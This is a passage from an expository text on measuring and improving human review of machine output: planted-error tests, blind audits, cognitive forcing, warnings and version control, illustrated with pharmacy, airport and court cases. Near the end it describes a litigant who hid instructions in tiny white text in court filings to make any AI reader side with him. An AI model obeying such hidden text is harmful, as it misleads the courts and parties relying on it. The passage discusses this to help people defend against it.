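2. Run every error through the current checks and keep only those that pass. Without this step, the test measures the reviewer's ordinary miss rate.
3. Put the errors into the normal queue, at normal times and in normal volume. Staff may know that planting happens, but not when.
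4. Make sure that the system withholds each planted item after the reviewer's decision, so that no patient receives it.
5. Count how many the reviewer stops for the right reason.

Suppose a hospital plants 200 such prescriptions and its pharmacists stop 120. They have missed 80, so their conditional miss rate is 40%. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) = 0.40 ± 0.07

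or about 33% to 47%. With only 20 planted errors and 8 misses, the estimate would still be 40%, but the interval would run from about 22% to 61%, too wide to show whether a remedy had worked.

Waiting for real errors takes much longer. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

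The interval accounts only for chance, but planting can also distort the result because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If a third of the 200 planted errors looked artificial and the pharmacists stopped all of those, their 80 misses came from only about 133 realistic errors, a miss rate of 60%.

Planting errors also makes them more common, which lowers the miss rate through the prevalence effect. If a pharmacist checks 200 prescriptions a day and about one contains a real error, ten planted errors a day would raise the error rate from 0.5% to about 5%, and a team of ten would finish the test in two days. One planted error a day would only double the error rate, but the same team would need 20 working days. The slower test gives a better estimate of the pharmacists' usual miss rate.

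### False weapons in real luggage

Airports plant test threats as a permanent part of screening. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's luggage and records whether the security officer reports it. The projected images make threats less rare, give officers feedback they almost never get from real threats, and let airports measure each officer's performance. Many countries require the method. At many airports, EU rules require an officer who scores below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before screening luggage again.

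The accuracy of the measurement depends on how realistic the projected images are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers detected 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, deliberately including extra threats that had been missed. After correcting for this, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

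If officers recognised and reported every unrealistic image, the 12% of images they missed all came from the remaining 66%, and their miss rate on realistic threats was about 18%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the raters knew that every image contained a false threat and had just spent an hour learning what flaws to look for, and they judged only 14% of the images artificial in general. The problem was concentrated in images that placed the threat among loose items in a tray, which a planner could fix. Raters found a flaw or an unrealistic situation in 65% of these images, compared with 8% of those that placed the threat in a bag.

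Planting false threats permanently keeps the higher prevalence from distorting the score, because officers who see false threats every week always work at that prevalence. The score would no longer describe their normal work if the airport switched the system off. Similarly, if a hospital planted errors for only one month, its pharmacist would be more alert that month than for the rest of the year, and the score would overstate the pharmacist's usual performance.

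### Auditing approved items

A *blind re-audit* needs no artificial errors. The organisation gives a random sample of approved items to experts who have more time than the reviewer and do not know what the software or the reviewer decided. It should mix in some items that the reviewer stopped, because experts who know that every item has passed may relax as the reviewer did.

Suppose the pharmacists review 10,000 prescriptions that have passed the software and stop 30 real errors. Auditors recheck 2,000 of the approved ones and find 4 more. This suggests that about 20 errors escaped, so the pharmacists missed 20 of 50, or 40%. But because the estimate depends on only four discoveries, its 95% interval is wide, from about 15% to 63%. The audit required 2,000 careful reviews and gave a much less precise figure than the 200 planted errors did.

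Auditors also miss errors, probably including some of those the pharmacists found hard, so the true rate is likely to be higher than an audit shows. Auditors can reduce this problem by using information the pharmacists never had, such as a new measurement of the patient's weight or a record of what happened after the drug was given. The audit is mainly useful for showing what real escaped errors look like. If most of them involve kidney function and most of the planted errors were misplaced decimal points, the planted test mainly measured how well the pharmacists catch a different kind of error.

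### Recording the verdict before and after advice

Neither planting nor auditing shows why a reviewer missed an error. Researchers can learn more by recording her judgement twice, before and after she sees the machine's output. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures of this kind. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their first answer to the machine's. *Weight of advice* works for numbers as well:

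weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (machine's answer − first answer)

If the pharmacist first works out a dose of 200 milligrams, sees that the software recommends 400 and settles on 350, the pharmacist has moved 150 of the 200 milligrams towards the software's advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. That weight is too high if the right dose was 200 and too low if it was 400, so the measure needs to be reported separately for good and bad advice.

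Recording the pharmacists' judgements of planted errors before and after they see the software's verdict can separate misses caused by errors that are hard for both to detect from misses caused by the verdict. Suppose the pharmacists object to 140 of the 200 errors before they learn that the software passed them, and then withdraw 20 of their objections. Of the 80 errors they miss in total, they missed 60 before the verdict could have influenced them and the other 20 because of it.

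This probably understates the software's influence, because recording an opinion first is itself a remedy for it. A pharmacist who has to record a first opinion must search each prescription, whereas in ordinary work she might see that the software has passed it and search less. A fairer comparison would show the software's pass from the start for some planted errors, chosen at random.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's verdict

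Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this remedy as one form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. They analysed the work of 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time.

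Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues combined the results of the three forcing designs.

| People who picked the right ingredient to replace | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
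|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people had lost on the AI's mistakes, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. The gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions would by itself have raised overall accuracy by about 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by 1 point, so people probably also rejected some good advice. Every group did worse than the AI would have done alone.

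The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a delay. It suggests that deciding first gives only limited protection if people can change their decision. If those who decided first began with the same accuracy as people who had no AI, many of them must have abandoned a right answer. An organisation could instead let the first objection stand until a colleague has resolved it, though this would cause more false alarms.

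Forcing also reduces goodwill. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they did best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least. A busy professional may type any first answer just to reach the next screen. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before an AI model shows its evidence, but they warn that compulsory checks can become a formality and that a person's first mistake can itself become an anchor. They have not yet tested the protocol on accountants.

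Deciding first is harder to arrange for a final reviewer than for someone receiving advice. If the software blocks every prescription it flags, the pharmacist knows that anything on her screen has passed. The hospital can hide the verdict only by sending her the flagged prescriptions too, and blocking them afterwards whatever she decides. In the earlier example, software flagged 45 of 1,000 prescriptions, so sending her all 1,000 would add less than 5% to her work. It would also raise the share of her prescriptions that contain errors from 0.5% to 5%, without planting any. Her decisions on the flagged prescriptions would show how well she finds errors that the software can find. She would still know that the software was there, so her effort might not fully recover.

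### Making verification cheaper than acceptance

People may accept a machine's answer because checking it takes nearly as much work as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its proposed route went through a wall.

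Highlighting the AI's route made little difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced how often people accepted wrong exits. The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because the list was hard to follow. The effort of following explanations may be one reason why they so often fail to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers.

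In a follow-up, the highlighted route changed colour where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. But each person saw only about three wrong exits, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. A program that can tell when a route crosses a wall could also reject the route automatically, so nobody would need to review it.

Raising the benefit of checking also helped. Another 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last study, people were willing to give up part of their pay for a highlighted route, and more of it when the mazes were harder. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

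For a final reviewer, the comparable step is to put the evidence next to the claim, as in the fact-checking and court experiments where people saw quotations or links to the relevant page. This creates work mostly for designers, who have to find the right evidence for each decision. Many tasks are also harder to check than the maze, where a glance at the wall was enough to verify the answer.

Making verification easier helps less with errors that a machine has failed to flag, but a pass could at least come with a list of what the machine did and didn't check. If the screen shows "dose compared with weight; kidney test not considered", the pharmacist knows to check the kidney test.

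### Warning people about machine error

A warning takes almost no effort to give, so it is worth using even if its effect is small. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which people classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which made up 10 of them.

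| Experiment | What people were told | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | Warned, but worked without AI | 4% |

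The two statements about accuracy in the first experiment mean the same thing, but only the one that mentioned errors improved performance significantly compared with saying nothing, and only in the second half of the task. The difference between the two statements was not significant. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced errors from about 30% to 17%. When the researchers repeated the warning in the third experiment, it had almost no effect while the AI was on. People who worked alone made errors on 4% of these samples. The AI added 31 percentage points to that rate, and the warning removed only 3 of them.

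In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Ignorance of its faults therefore does not explain why they still followed it on samples that they could easily have classified themselves.

The warning did help once the AI was switched off. People who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% of those who had been warned and 6% of those who had never used it. Inaccurate warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a model that was fair. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) reports that attempts to reduce overreliance have had mixed results, and that some seem to make it worse by implying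 that the AI suits the task better than it does.

### Limiting volume

None of these remedies gives a reviewer more time. The pharmacist who has 2.4 minutes for each of 200 prescriptions could review only 53 a day if she gave each the 9 minutes it needs. The hospital would need nearly four pharmacists to review all 200 at that pace, or would have to release some without review.

Releasing some items unreviewed is not always an improvement. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/5). This chance is 38% for 2.4 minutes and 83% for 9 minutes.

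| How the pharmacist spends eight hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| All 200 prescriptions, 2.4 minutes each | 38% |
| 53 chosen at random, 9 minutes each | 22% |
| The 53 riskiest, if they contain half of the errors | 42% |
| The 53 riskiest, if they contain 80% of the errors | 67% |

Concentrating on a quarter of the prescriptions helps only if that quarter contains more than about 46% of the errors. This is a realistic target for some systems, since the 15% of sentences that Google DeepMind's routing rule sent to people contained nearly half of the AI's mistakes. But the table assumes that a pharmacist given 2.4 minutes spends all that time searching for errors. If she has stopped reading, the first row falls towards zero and almost any limit would be better.

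A hospital can test a limit by varying the daily quota between weeks and comparing miss rates on planted errors. The quota has to vary at random because busy weeks may also bring more difficult prescriptions. Any estimate of savings should account for the time people spend on review. Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in investigations, describes in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced employee. He argues that this may be a sensible exchange, but the organisation should know that it is making it.

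### Practising without the aid

The usual answer to lost skill is regular work without the machine, which Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. But Vicente and Matute's results suggest that switching the aid off may not be enough. People who had never been warned kept repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was removed, and they had received no feedback during the task that would have corrected them. Reviewers who practise on ordinary work, where feedback is rare, might therefore only repeat what they learned from the machine.

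Reviewing past cases with known answers avoids this problem and puts nobody at risk. A pharmacist who meets five real errors in a week could also review 20 old ones in a half-hour session, learning the answer after each. This would take a little over 1% of a 40-hour week and give her five times as many errors to learn from.

The hospital could test whether the sessions help by randomly assigning half of its pharmacists to them and comparing how well both groups catch planted errors in their normal work. Scores from the sessions would be misleading because errors are common there and the pharmacists know to look for them.

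### Using the version that the reviewer approved

A reviewer can find every error and still fail to prevent harm if a different version goes out. A lawyer gave this explanation in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a judgment of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal. His petition cited a non-existent decision, supposedly by the same court, and real decisions that did not support his argument. The court dismissed the petition on 30 June and ordered him to explain why it should not punish him.

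The lawyer replied that he normally used AI software to research and write a first draft, then checked every citation and revised the text. He said he had done so in this case and removed the false citations, but had mixed up the versions during final edits and filed the AI's original draft. He promised to check in future that he was filing the correct version.

On 12 August the court ruled that his account, whether or not it was true, did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed. It referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. The court also found that the corrected draft he said he had meant to file too left out the controlling law, settled since at least 1979, under which the court had no power to hear the petition.

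The corrected draft shows a weakness that version control would not have fixed. Checking every citation in an AI's draft can reveal cases that do not exist, but not cases that the draft should have mentioned. The lawyer would have had to do his own research to find those.

Karl Hopkins concludes from the case that approval should apply to one specific version, so that any later change is visible. Jarmak describes how to build this into software. Each version has its own identity, and a corrected version needs a new approval. The release system must also be able to block any version that lacks approval, because otherwise a rejection is only advisory.

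The rule matters most for good reviewers. If an unreviewed version goes out 5% of the time, the effective miss rate rises only from 40% to 43% for a weak reviewer, but from 2% to 6.9% for a good one. A planted-error test will detect these unreviewed releases only if it tracks each item through to release. A test that ended at the reviewer's signature would have credited the lawyer with catching the citations he removed.

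The reviewer must also be able to see everything in the file she approves. In another case that Karl Hopkins describes, a man representing himself hid instructions in tiny white text in court documents, so that any AI system reading them would agree with him. The attempt failed because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter. If a clerk had checked those pages by eye and approved them for an AI system to process, she would have approved instructions she had never read.

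The drawback of strict version control is that reviewers must approve a document again after every change. If even a corrected comma requires new approval, reviewers will soon sign the second version without reading it. Showing them only what has changed since their last approval would make the repeat check quicker.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies act on different causes of a missed error.

| Remedy | Restores independence | Restores effort | Reduces load | Main cost |
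|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the verdict | Yes, if the first answer counts | Yes | No | Time, and staff dislike it |
| Mixing flagged items with passed ones | Mostly | Probably | No | A few more items to review |
| Evidence that is quick to check | No | Yes | Somewhat | Design work |
| Warnings | No | A little | No | Very small |
| Limits on volume | No | Only if staff use the time | Yes | More staff, or unreviewed items |
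| Practice on past cases | Partly | Partly | No | Staff time |
| Permanent planted errors with feedback | No | Yes | No | Preparing realistic errors |

In the example with 200 planted errors, the pharmacists missed 60 before they saw the software's verdict and 20 because of it. Making their review fully independent of the software would therefore cut their miss rate only from 40% to 30%. If most of the 60 misses happened late in long shifts, the hospital should limit how much each pharmacist reviews. If they happened throughout the shifts, the errors are probably hard for people to see, and more time or motivation may not help much.

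In that case the money is better spent on an earlier layer. Suppose 60 of the 200 planted errors involved kidney function, and the pharmacists missed 50 of those. If a new software rule compared every dose with the kidney test and caught all 60, the number of errors that escaped would fall from 80 to 30. The pharmacists' conditional miss rate would fall from 40% to 21% (30 of the remaining 140), even though they worked the same way as before. The hospital would then have to measure again, because the pharmacists might relax once they heard about the new rule.

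Sometimes the organisation should remove the human step. Reviewing an item is worth the time it takes if

q × c × L > r + (1 − q) × f × F

where q is the chance that the item is wrong, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a missed error, r is the time a review takes, f is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly stops, and F is the time lost to each false alarm. In the hospital example, q is 0.5%, L is 6,000 minutes and r is 2.4 minutes. If the pharmacist stops 2% of correct prescriptions and each false alarm takes 10 minutes, the right-hand side comes to about 2.6 minutes.

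A pharmacist who catches 60% of the errors saves 18 minutes per prescription, so the review is clearly worthwhile. One who catches 5%, like the testers who reviewed the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier had allowed, saves 1.5 minutes, which is less time than the review takes. Even at 60%, the review takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 7 in 10,000 of the prescriptions the software passes are wrong.

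Reviewers can also lower accuracy directly. Assuming each trial in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had one right answer, people changed the AI's answer from right to wrong in 20.8% of trials and from wrong to right in at most 9.7%. Following the AI every time would have been at least 11 percentage points more accurate. A final reviewer who can only stop items does less damage of this kind, because a false alarm usually causes a delay rather than a wrong result.

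The formula leaves out several reasons to keep a human reviewer. The law may require one, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems from December 2027. A person may also notice a kind of error that nobody thought to plant, so a low score on planted errors does not show that the review is worthless. And some losses are too large or permanent to average against minutes of staff time. An organisation that decides to remove the review should first remove it for a random share of items and audit the results blind, because the reviewer's objections may have been its only regular source of information about what the software misses.
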